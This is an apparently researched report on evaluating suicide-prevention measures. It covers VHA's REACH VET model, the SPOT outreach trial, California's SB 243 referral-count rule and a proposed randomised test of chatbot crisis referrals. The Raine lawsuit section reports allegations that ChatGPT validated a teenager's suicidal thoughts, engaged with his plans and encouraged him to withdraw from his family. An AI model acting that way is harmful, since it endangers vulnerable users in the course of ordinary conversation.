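Even if VHA contacted 50 times as many patients, it would still miss more than 70% of the deaths. According to GAO, VA acknowledges in its national strategy that outreach to small high-risk groups can't significantly reduce the overall veteran suicide rate. About three in five veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had not received VHA care that year or the year before, so most of them would never have had a risk score.

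The rarity of suicide also explains the low positive predictive value. A detector's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate, and it multiplies the odds that a person is a true case:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

REACH VET's ratio is about 1.9% / 0.1% = 19. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of similar algorithms and found an average ratio of 9.9 for suicide, so VHA's model is good by this measure. But an average VHA patient's chance of dying by suicide in a given month is 2.85 in 100,000, so a flagged patient's chance is 19 times that, or only 0.054%. About 2% of people recently treated in hospital for self-harm die by suicide within a year, and in that group a ratio of 20 would put a flagged person's chance at 29%.

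### Poor prediction and useful care

A detector's accuracy is separate from a programme's benefit. The number of deaths outreach prevents is the number that would otherwise occur among flagged patients, multiplied by the share it averts. If the calls prevented a quarter of the 3.4 deaths a month, they would save about ten lives a year. That would be worthwhile, but it would reduce VHA's total by less than 0.5%. The calls could also prevent attempts, which are far more common than deaths in this group, or restart treatment for patients who had stopped coming.

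Successful outreach can make the algorithm look less accurate, because the accuracy study counts a veteran whose life was saved by a call as a false alarm. Harris and colleagues think this effect was small, since the evaluations found no fall in deaths. They also caution that the model's low accuracy doesn't make the programme ineffective.

Spittal and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from their 53 studies. They argue that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, because most people who go on to harm themselves will be classed as low risk and may be denied help. For patients treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommend assessing everyone's needs instead. Their objection is strongest when a low score excludes patients from scarce, intensive care. REACH VET, by contrast, adds a review and a call, and Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) point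 out in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* that patients below its cut-off still receive care under VHA's guidelines.

But clinicians' time is limited, and some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't respond. Ronald Kessler, who helped build the model, told the outlet that VA could find three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money, by applying a different model to recently hospitalized patients. This seems a better criticism than the 0.05% figure because it compares REACH VET with another use of the same resources.

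VHA replaced the model in June 2025, so none of these results describes the current version. REACH VET 2.0 uses 650 predictors, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it identifies cases better. The new model also considers military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, after journalists reported that the old one treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly affect women. But even if the 0.1% of veterans ranked at highest risk now had 60 times the average suicide rate, 94% of suicides would occur outside that group.

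### What a chatbot company could copy

A chatbot company could copy most of the design. With users' permission, it could run its current detector on conversations from before a feature's launch and compare the people it would have flagged with later users and with those just below the threshold. It could also log each step from flag to contact, as VHA did. The outcome might be the share of users who disclose suicidal ideation in later conversations. That measure would miss people who leave the app, whereas death certificates also cover veterans who never return to the clinic.

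The company should not copy the way Harris and colleagues measured accuracy, because REACH VET predicts future deaths from years of medical history, while a chatbot's detector usually looks for risk in what someone is writing now. It would be fairer to compare the detector's results with the judgments of clinicians who read the conversations blind, as in the Ash audit.

Measuring suicide attempts and deaths requires records that a chatbot company doesn't have. VHA counted attempts from its own staff's reports and found deaths by searching the National Death Index. It needed the index because its facilities report only about one in three suicides among their patients, according to McCarthy. A company would learn of far fewer, and to search the index it would need identifying details that many users never give. VHA also did its evaluation as part of routine operations, exempt from informed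 consent. A company that matched chat logs to death certificates would be unlikely to get the same exemption.

Large chatbot companies have the sample sizes that VHA lacks. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people a week is close to the 1.4 million patients that Dent and colleagues would need, though the company might need more people if its users die by suicide less often than flagged veterans do. OpenAI could also avoid the assumptions behind triple differences by assigning the feature at random, as researchers assigned outreach in a trial of patients with suicidal thoughts.

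## A trial of low-cost outreach to patients with suicidal thoughts

REACH VET's evaluators had to estimate how flagged veterans would have fared without outreach. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) could observe how patients fared without outreach, because they randomly assigned 18,882 patients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts to be offered one of two programmes or nothing extra. Staff in four American health systems delivered the programmes mostly by online message. Neither reduced self-harm, and patients offered one of them harmed themselves more often than patients offered nothing extra.

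The programmes were designed to be cheap because a health system can't give a full course of structured psychotherapy to everyone who reports suicidal thoughts on a form, even though such therapy had reduced repeat self-harm among volunteers. In *SPOT*, a talk named after the trial's acronym, Simon explained the budget. If a programme cut the risk of self-harm from 4% to 3%, a system would have to offer it to 100 people to prevent one case. Emergency or hospital care for that case costs about $9,000, so the programme would pay for itself only if it cost $90 a person or less.

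### Randomising first and asking afterwards

Every week, software at each site searched medical records for adults who had filled in the PHQ-9 at an outpatient visit and reported thoughts of death or self-harm on "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". In the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) expected about 4% of such patients to attempt suicide within 18 months. Patients also had to have used the health system's online messaging and be insured by the system, so that claims would show any treatment they received elsewhere. The software excluded people with dementia or a developmental delay and those who needed an interpreter.

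The same software then randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to an offer of one of the two programmes. Staff wrote to the patients in the programme groups only after this assignment, to ask whether they wanted to take part. The researchers never contacted patients in the usual care group.

This is a modified form of the Zelen design, which Marvin Zelen proposed in 1979. In an ordinary trial, people agree to take part before randomisation, so the results leave out everyone who ignored or refused the invitation. Those results can show whether a treatment works in people who want it, but a health system deciding whether to message all its patients with suicidal thoughts needs to know how the messages affect all of them, including those they annoy. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, add that the design spares the control group the disappointment of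 learning about a programme they can't have, which might affect their outcomes.

The design works only if researchers can find participants and measure outcomes using existing records. A survey would get answers from different kinds of people in each group, since an unwelcome offer might discourage some people from replying.

It also requires an ethics board to waive consent to randomisation, which a board can do only if the research adds no more than minimal risk. Some reviewers doubted that a study of suicidal patients could qualify. In the protocol, Simon and colleagues answered that the patients were already at risk and that the study added only an offer they were free to refuse. They acknowledged that either programme might affect some people badly. In a later article on the design, they also conceded that randomising people without asking them infringes on their autonomy even if it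 does them no harm.

### The two programmes

Both programmes lasted up to 12 months and added to patients' existing care. Staff with master's degrees in mental health sent up to three rounds of invitations.

In **care management**, the patient regularly filled in an online version of the Columbia scale, which produced a risk score from 0 to 5. The care manager used the score to recommend how soon the patient should see someone. The recommendation was a specialist appointment within two weeks for a score of 3 and within two working days for a 5. The care manager also passed the recommendation to the patient's clinicians and helped with obstacles to getting care.

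**Skills training** taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a structured treatment that combines individual and group sessions. The skills were two forms of mindfulness, paced breathing, and acting against the urge that a painful emotion brings. Patients watched videos by clinicians and by people who had been suicidal, and practised with worksheets. A coach sent encouragement after each visit to the site and reminders to people who had stopped visiting. The videos later became part of the website of Now Matters Now, whose head, Ursula Whiteside, was one of the trial's researchers.

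### Self-harm over 18 months

The researchers looked for self-harm in medical records, insurance claims and state death records. They couldn't reliably separate suicide attempts from non-suicidal self-injury in these records. The numbers of patients randomised come from Simon and Shortreed's 2021 slides, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*. Hazard ratios above 1 favour usual care.

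| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 6,256 | 6,314 | 6,312 |
| Analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Took part in the programme at all | | 31% | 39% |
| Patients with self-harm, fatal or not | 162 (3.10%) | 172 (3.27%) | 206 (3.92%) |
| Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) | | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Hazard ratio, only self-harm leading to death or hospital admission | | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |
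| Hazard ratio, including injuries that may have been self-harm | | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |

Of the 540 patients who harmed themselves, 45 died. The percentages are slightly higher than the raw counts imply, apparently because they allow for people who left before 18 months, usually by changing insurer. About 72% of patients had full follow-up. The published abstract gives 3.27% for both usual care and care management, which looks like an error. The table's figure for usual care, 3.10%, comes from Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) and fits the counts much better.

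The difference of 0.82 percentage points between skills training and usual care means one more person harming themselves for about every 120 offered the training. The researchers used wider intervals than the usual 95% ones because they were making two comparisons. The interval for skills training still narrowly excludes 1, so the true relative increase could be anywhere from trivial to more than half.

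For care management, the interval rules out the 25% reduction that health system leaders said they would need before adopting such a programme, but it does not rule out a reduction of up to 16%.

### What willing users alone would have shown

The groups in this table come from Simon and Shortreed's counts. The last column comes from the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), which reports the same order of risk in both programmes.

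| Response to the offer | Care management | Skills training | Risk of self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 21.6% | 12.8% | Lowest |
| Never replied | 44.3% | 44.6% | Intermediate |
| Took part, but for less than three months | 5.1% | 26.5% | Highest |
| Took part for longer than three months | 25.9% | 12.3% | Intermediate |

The remaining 3% or so never got an offer, mostly because a clinician or the study staff judged them too ill to take part.

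If a company had run the skills programme without a control group, it could not have measured the programme's effect by comparing people who kept going with those who stopped or declined, because people's reasons for stopping or declining are connected with their risk. Someone who declines may be feeling better, and someone who stops after a month may have stopped because of a crisis. The company could have found less self-harm among people who kept going for three months than among those who gave up sooner, and concluded that regular use protects people. Comparing everyone who took part with those who declined would probably have made the same programme look dangerous. Dropping the people who never took part from the programme groups wouldn't allow a fair comparison with usual care either, because nobody can tell which patients in usual care would have accepted an offer.

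User feedback would also have been encouraging. *Brief Interventions via Electronic Health Record Messaging for Population-Based Suicide Prevention*, which describes the pilot work, reports that visitors to the Now Matters Now site said their suicidal thoughts and negative emotions eased while they used it. Both findings could be true, since an exercise can calm someone for ten minutes without changing what they do over the next year and a half.

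This kind of selection also affected the trial's safety checks. An independent board reviewed the figures three times a year for signs of harm, but an ethics board had ruled that these reviews must leave out patients who had actively refused a programme. That removed the people at lowest risk from the programme groups and nobody from usual care. At the last review, the figures crossed the threshold for concern. The analysts then added the missing patients, the figures fell back below the threshold, and the trial continued. Shortreed advises including everyone randomised in such reviews, which would also apply to a chatbot company monitoring a new feature for harm.

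### Why the training might have done harm

Chance is one candidate, though a weak one, since the difference had a *p* value of 0.02.

Another possible explanation is that the training changed how much self-harm the records captured. Patients in touch with a coach may have been more willing to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. The researchers planned the analyses in the last two rows of the results table to check this. Patients have less choice about seeking care when an injury is severe, yet the estimated increase in severe self-harm was just as large, at 34%. When the researchers added injuries that might have been self-harm, which makes the count depend less on what patients admitted, the increase shrank to 17%. Greater candour may therefore explain part of the increase, although adding accidental injuries to every group would also move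 the ratio toward 1. Neither result was statistically significant on its own.

The training doesn't seem to have reduced patients' use of other treatment. According to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, patients in all three groups used other mental health services about equally.

The researchers, quoted by The Mental Elf, suggest that some patients found these limited programmes unsatisfying and became more discouraged. Someone who finally responds to an offer of help and gets a breathing video might conclude that nothing will work. The participation figures fit this explanation. In both programmes, people who took part briefly were at highest risk, and skills training had about five times as many brief participants as care management (1,649 against 315). But the figures would look the same if patients who were getting worse tended to drop out,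 so the explanation is plausible but untested.

Simon also blames the lack of feedback. He told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that staff sending messages couldn't tell how a patient was reacting to them, and that a team shouldn't keep contacting someone who finds the contact unhelpful. The reminders went mainly to people who had stopped visiting the site, a group that may have included many of those who disliked it.

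### The critics and the researchers' answers

In an editorial published with the results, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University argued that the problem may have been how the systems delivered the programmes, not the therapies behind them. The trial can't settle this because, although staff had about 14 hours of training and regular supervision, the protocol ruled out detailed fidelity checks, such as reading the messages they sent. Simon and Shortreed partly agree, describing the skills programme in their slides as much less intensive than effective DBT, with fewer skills and no group sessions.

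The Mental Elf asks why the researchers chose those four skills and compares the choice to taking a few questions out of a validated questionnaire. The protocol explains the choice by citing earlier research that had linked the use of DBT skills to the benefits of the full therapy, but that link doesn't show that the skills work without a therapist.

Stanley and Dixon also thought the trial had enrolled the wrong people. In a passage quoted by the psychiatrist David Gratzer, they say that most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves and that only 2.5% of the patients had a history of self-harm, so the trial was probably too small to detect a benefit. This criticism is less convincing, mainly because the trial was large enough to rule out the benefit it was designed to detect from care management, and to find harm from the training. Also, Simon and Shortreed's slides give a similar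 figure, about 2%, but it counts only patients with self-harm recorded in the past year, so it would miss older episodes and any that never reached a doctor.

The programmes might still have suited some patients better than others. Simon and Shortreed compared 14 kinds of subgroup for each programme, 28 tests in all, and two gave a *p* value below 0.05. Both suggested that care management did relatively better, one among people diagnosed with a personality disorder and the other among people with a past injury or poisoning. Chance alone would produce one or two such results.

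A more important limitation for chatbots is that every patient had access to specialist mental health care, and usual care in these systems already included risk assessment and safety plans, according to SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022). Someone with no clinician might gain more from a modest programme, or might be more discouraged by it. The exercises are similar to what chatbots now offer people in distress, so a company can't assume they are harmless because they are gentle.

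The researchers argue more broadly that their results count against these two programmes, not against looking for patients at risk. Simon and Shortreed also ask whether they skipped a step by going from trials with a few hundred motivated volunteers to one with thousands of people who hadn't asked for either programme. Simon later said that the trial had gone straight to testing effects on suicidal behaviour without first establishing that people would engage and that their suicidal thoughts would lessen. But a trial that measured only suicidal thoughts might have been falsely reassuring. *Effectiveness of online and mobile telephone applications (‘apps’)*, a review of 14 studies up to March 2017, found that digital self-help was associated with lower scores for suicidal ideation, but found no evidence of an effect on self-harm or suicide attempts.

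### Other trials of brief help

An older trial also raises the possibility that brief help can harm some people. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care*, a systematic review, includes this trial, in which Bennewith and colleagues studied general practice patients who had harmed themselves. Overall, patients offered the intervention repeated self-harm somewhat more often, but this could have been due to chance (rate ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.68). With the intervention, the odds of repeating self-harm were 43% lower among patients with an earlier history of it but 32% higher among those without one. The intervention hardly changed how many patients saw their doctor within six weeks (58% versus 57%), so it is unclear how it could have produced either effect.

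If that split is real, brief help may suit people who have repeatedly harmed themselves better than people who have only thought about it. But Simon and Shortreed found that the effect of skills training didn't differ detectably between patients with and without recorded self-harm.

Evidence from people treated in hospital is more encouraging. Keyworth, Leather and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm*, cite earlier findings that making "if-then" plans, which pair a difficult situation with a chosen response, reduced self-harm among people admitted after harming themselves. The Washington primary care trial, in which suicide attempts fell by 25%, also involved fairly brief help, but the patients' own clinics asked about suicide and made the safety plans. The outreach patients heard from a care manager or coach they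 had never met, so the two trials differ in both who contacted patients and what they offered.

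## California's rule that companion chatbots report referral counts

From July 2027, a California law will require companies that run companion chatbots to report how many times a year they refer users to a crisis service. Oregon and Washington passed similar rules in 2026. Lawmakers have started with a much simpler measure than the self-harm counts by Simon and colleagues, who had medical records that chatbot companies lack.

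### What SB 243 requires

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243) in October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Bots that only do customer service or answer questions about a video game are exempt. A legislative analysis contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with apps marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that the definition depends on what a system can do, so it may also cover general-purpose chatbots. It is unclear whether the largest services will have to report.

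The operator of a companion chatbot has four duties concerning suicide:

- **Crisis protocol.** It must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a hotline, text line or similar service when a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm.
- **Publication.** It must describe the protocol on its website.
- **Measurement.** It must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".
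- **Annual report.** From 1 July 2027, it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year, and describe its protocols. The office then posts the data online.

The first reports should therefore cover 2026. They may contain only the listed items and no personal information about users. This protects privacy, but gives operators no obvious place to report how many users they have or how accurate their detector is, unless they include test results in the description of their protocols.

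According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought the subject up. It would also have required regular audits by an independent third party. The final law requires no audits and replaces both counts with the number of referrals. If legislators had kept the count of detections alongside the count of referrals, readers could have compared the two as a rough check on fidelity.

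Proposals to amend the law have mostly concerned matters other than referral counts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) analyses a January 2026 bill about minors and sexually explicit material. The bill did not change the duty to report referral counts, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed that duty in its April summary of the law.

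### Why the same count can mean different things

If each flagged user gets one referral, a service's yearly count is the number of true cases its detector catches plus the number of false alarms. The count rises if the service gains users, if more of them are in distress, if the detector catches a larger share of true cases, or if it raises more false alarms. Readers can't tell from the total alone which of these happened. The table gives an invented example of two services that would report the same number.

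| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users at risk | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 20% |
| Users at risk who get a referral | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Other users who get a referral | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **Reported count** | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| Uptake among users at risk who get a referral | 10% | 2% |
| Users at risk who contact a crisis service | 900 | 160 |
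| As a share of all users at risk | 9% | 0.4% |

Service B misses 32,000 people at risk, while Service A misses 1,000. Dividing their referral counts by the number of users doesn't reveal this difference, because both services have a million users. If B raised its sensitivity to 80%, its referral count would rise to 34,000, and a newspaper might report that the app had become more dangerous. If A's detector began to wrongly flag 1% of users who weren't at risk, up from about 0.1%, its count would nearly double to 18,900 without the service reaching any more people at risk.

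The example assumes one referral per person, but SB 243 requires a count of referrals, not people. In simulations by Nepal and colleagues, a user who kept refusing help would have received about 11 recommendations from Gemini 3.7 Flash and about one from Claude Opus 5.5. If each recommendation counted, Google would report about 11 times as many referrals as Anthropic for the same user. The statute doesn't specify how to count a banner that stays on the screen, or whether to exclude users outside California. A yearly total may also combine several models that make referrals at different rates.

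### The Raine lawsuit

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death shows how little can be learned from a referral count, even about one person. Adam, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI said in a November court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Claims Journal (2025). The company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years and about people who had ignored his cries for help.

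Adam's father told a US Senate subcommittee that a chatbot gave Adam "cursory hotline resources" but kept engaging with his plans, validated his darkest thoughts and encouraged him to withdraw from his family (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that ChatGPT often gave no crisis resources at all.

Other available counts include the number of messages OpenAI's systems flagged, which Tech Policy Press quotes from the family's complaint, and the number of hotline alerts, which Storyboard18 repeats from a Washington Post article. The Post based its article on an analysis shared by the family's lawyers, according to a passage quoted by Currier (2025).

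| What the figure counts | Number | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Times ChatGPT pointed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people | More than 100 | OpenAI |
| Suicide hotline alerts, December to April | 74 | Family's lawyers |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 | Family's complaint |
| Messages flagged with over 50% confidence | 181 | Family's complaint |
| Messages flagged with over 90% confidence | 23 | Family's complaint |
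| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 | Family's complaint |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 | Family's complaint |

The first two figures are compatible because only OpenAI's includes suggestions to talk to someone he trusted. Under a rule like California's, this one teenager's hotline alerts would have added about 74 to the company's referral count. The number of detections could be 377 or 23, depending on the confidence threshold.

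The two sides disagree mainly about what else ChatGPT told him and whether it contributed to his death. SB 243 requires operators to prevent harmful content and give referrals, but they have to count only the referrals. The dropped requirement to report how often a chatbot brings up suicide would have come closer to measuring what the family complains about. That count would have been ambiguous too, because a chatbot also brings up suicide when it urges someone to call a suicide hotline.

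These figures come from parties to a lawsuit. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. None of the wrongful-death cases against OpenAI had reached trial by late December 2025, and a court has since brought several mental health cases together in a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI.

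The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that soon after the family sued, OpenAI said some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations. A yearly total of referrals couldn't reveal this fault, because it doesn't show whether they came only at the start of a conversation or continued as the user's situation got worse.

### What "evidence-based" can mean

The usefulness of a referral count depends on how well the operator detects suicidal ideation, but SB 243 doesn't define the "evidence-based methods" that operators must use. One operator might ask users questions from a validated instrument such as the Columbia scale. Another might cite published research in which a different language model recognised suicidal ideation in text. A third might have clinicians review a sample of its own users' conversations and compare their judgements with the detector's. Only the third would know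 how well its detector works in its own product, and the statute doesn't clearly require such a check.

In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson doubts that any existing method clearly meets the standard. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them short surveys during the day, but both approaches depend on what people choose to disclose, and there is little agreement on which signals best predict risk.

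SB 243 concerns suicidal ideation that a user expresses, so a detector has to recognise what someone has written, which is a lower bar than predicting what they will do. Supportiv's detector flagged 87.5% of the cases its moderators identified, which suggests that useful measurement is possible even though prediction is poor.

Hanson's second and stronger objection is that chatbots often miss passive suicidal ideation. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death without thinking about how or when it would happen, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The law makes no exception for passive thoughts, so an operator whose chatbot misses them will report too few referrals. Its low count could then be mistaken for evidence that its users are well.

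Improving the detector also creates a privacy problem. The operator has to infer users' mental state from their messages, and Hanson notes that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of inferred health data. A Vermont law lets people revoke consent, which could leave those most at risk out of the data companies use to build and test detectors. The published count may be anonymous, but software has to examine very personal conversations to produce it.

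### Oregon, Washington and other states

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares their rules with California's, using the text quoted in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for detection | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | "Evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | "Reasonable methods" for identifying suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders |
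| Required response | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to 988, or optionally a youth line for users under 25; further intervention if the user continues to express risk | Automated or human referral to crisis resources |
| Where the count appears | Report to a state office, which posts it | Annual report on a public website | Operator's website and app |

Gluck comments that Washington has no comparable reporting requirement, but the Washington provision in the same chart requires operators to publish how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) also reads both new laws as requiring operators to publish referral counts each year.

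The three states' counts won't measure quite the same thing. A referral for an eating disorder clearly belongs in Washington's total but may not in California's. An operator with one worldwide protocol might publish the same figure in all three states, while another might calculate a separate figure for each.

Oregon's law does the most to address what happens after a referral. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the operator must follow clinical best practices in providing "additional intervention", a term the law doesn't define. This could mean asking what is keeping the person from calling, or checking whether they are safe. A chatbot that did this instead of repeating the 988 number might help the user more while adding fewer referrals to the published total.

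Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. According to Hanson, most of the laws that require a suicide protocol also require some reporting, typically of total referrals. Connecticut's SB 5 instead emphasises the quality of the response, which must draw on "clinical best practices and expertise". Quality seems closer to what matters than the number of referrals, but it is harder to quantify.

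### What the FDA's advisers wanted to monitor

In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a related issue, monitoring AI therapy products after release. The meeting covered only medical devices, meaning products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, so the committee's advice doesn't apply to general-purpose chatbots. The FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression.

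FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists many more measures than any of the three state laws. Before release, the committee wanted to know how often a device missed safety events. After release, it wanted developers to watch for performance drift as models change, track overuse, and give patients and clinicians a way to report harm. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that monitoring should collect evidence similar to that gathered before release and follow trends over time, and could include users' reports of their symptoms. Of these measures, symptom reports come closest to showing whether a product helps.

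Speakers disagreed about who should do this work. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should test their own systems continually while the FDA audited the process. Researchers from MIT wanted companies to let outsiders simulate crises on their systems. Diana Zuckerman, a critic of the FDA's approach, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change so often. Her concern would apply even more to a state office that receives reports from many chatbot companies, which is one reason to prefer a measure the office can handle.

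### The case for a simple count

Counting referrals costs little because software can record each one as it happens, whereas measuring sensitivity requires clinicians to read conversations. A small company could afford to report its referrals even if it couldn't afford to run a trial. The total also contains no information about individual users, while a survey or a link to medical records would need consent and careful data protection.

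A referral count can also expose large failures. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a companion app with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 such users each week, so a report of only 500 referrals for a whole year would warrant investigation. If a company's count fell suddenly but its number of users did not, its detector might be broken. These checks require user numbers from another source, but the referral count doesn't have to be precise.

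Comparability is the weakest of the claimed advantages. Posting every operator's figure in one place makes comparison easy, but the figures will mislead unless the state specifies what counts as a referral and which users to include. Even with common definitions, ranking operators by referral count would be a mistake, as Services A and B show.

Public counts may also change how companies behave. An operator worried about headlines could lower its count by making its detector less sensitive. One worried about lawsuits could make its detector more sensitive, since SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation but sets no penalty for an unnecessary referral. More referrals wouldn't necessarily make users safer, because users may stop noticing a message that appears too often. At the FDA meeting, Brooke Trainum, who works on psychiatric practice policy, said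 that people often ignore frequent alerts, though she was discussing alerts on patient dashboards.

The referral count would be much more informative alongside the number of different people referred, the number of active users and the detector's sensitivity. SB 243 doesn't allow these figures in the official report, but an operator could publish them on its website, where it already has to describe its protocol.

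## How an AI company could test a crisis feature in use

To find out whether referrals changed what users did next, a company needs a comparison group, not just a count of referrals. Some people who use chatbots will die by suicide, as some people in outpatient therapy do, and Insel argues that the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. Researchers haven't answered that question with scripted tests. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, nobody has shown that any clinically grounded test of general-purpose chatbots predicts what happens to high-risk users.

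*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying how often young people use the services that chatbots recommend. The researchers would then test whether chatbots can increase that use by addressing people's reasons for holding back, or by connecting them directly to a counsellor. All four researchers work for Crisis Text Line, which would receive some of those referrals. They note that outsiders can't do this research alone, because companies don't share their data on clicks. A company could do much of the research inside its own product, starting with a randomised comparison of two referrals.

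### Two versions of a referral

Version A is an ordinary referral. The chatbot names a local crisis service, offers buttons to call, text or chat, and continues the conversation. In version B, the chatbot gives the same contacts at the same moment, then asks what might stop the user from getting in touch and responds to the answer.

Chatbots rarely ask this question now, and Zuromski and colleagues say nobody has examined whether chatbots can address such barriers effectively. Both versions keep the conversation open because, as Saltz and Leibowicz argue, cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful.

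Everyone in the study gets crisis contacts, so nobody loses access to help by taking part. This means the study can't show whether giving contacts is better than giving none. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve a group that got no contacts, and California already requires companion chatbots to make referrals.

The company should write Version B's question and its replies to common concerns in advance, with the help of people who have been suicidal. If the model improvised them, the two versions might become more alike. Clinicians should read a few hundred conversations from each group to check that the model followed the assigned version. Every model update should reach both groups on the same day.

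### Eligibility and when to randomise

The study would enrol signed-in adults whose messages the detector flags for possible current suicidal ideation, in countries where a crisis service has agreed to take part. Anyone who has just harmed themselves or is about to would get the company's emergency response and would not be enrolled. Teenagers need a separate study because parental involvement complicates consent and safety. Zuromski and colleagues warn that involving a parent may put some young people at risk.

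Some flagged users will be writing fiction or worrying about a friend. They should stay in the main analysis, since they would see the referral in ordinary use too. For a second analysis, clinicians who don't know which version each user was assigned can identify the users who were in crisis themselves. The clinicians should read only what the user wrote before the referral, because the version may influence anything written after it.

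The software should randomise each person at their first flag, just before the referral appears. Koko randomised people at sign-up, and 96% of them never had a post flagged. Waiting until the flag also lets the software balance the groups by language and severity. Each person should then get the same version at every later flag, because seeing both would make the versions harder to compare.

If users know about a feature before they disclose anything, a company testing it should randomise accounts before anyone is flagged and count outcomes across all those accounts, not only the flagged ones. Trusted Contact, for instance, might make some people keep quiet, and the detector would then flag different kinds of people in the group with the feature than in the group without it.

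### What to measure at each step

| Step | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of true cases flagged, by language | Clinicians' blind reading of flagged and unflagged conversations |
| Display | Share of flagged users who saw the whole of their assigned version | App records |
| Action | Share who tapped a contact; in Version B, share who answered the question | App records |
| Answer | Share who reached a counsellor within seven days | Crisis service's totals for each version |
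| Other help | Contact with a clinician, relative or friend within seven days | Survey |
| Later safety | Suicidal ideation after 30 days; suicide attempts over a year | Survey; health records, with permission |

The main outcome would be the share of all users assigned to each version who reached a counsellor. Each version would have its own link and text keyword so that the crisis service could count these contacts. This avoids relying on self-report, which weakened the Koko trial. The count would miss people who dialled the number from memory, but the survey can identify them.

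Reaching a counsellor is still a proxy outcome. Zuromski and colleagues report that text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term, but that the evidence is insufficient to show they reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Suicidal ideation after 30 days is therefore the most important secondary outcome. If Version B increased contacts with counsellors but left people more suicidal a month later, the company should not adopt it.

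A transcript can't reliably show a person's mental state. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) points out that two people can write similar words in very different mental states, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. The article recommends asking people after a conversation how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, then following their sleep and behaviour. A next-day survey could cover all of this in a few questions.

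### Following up people who don't answer

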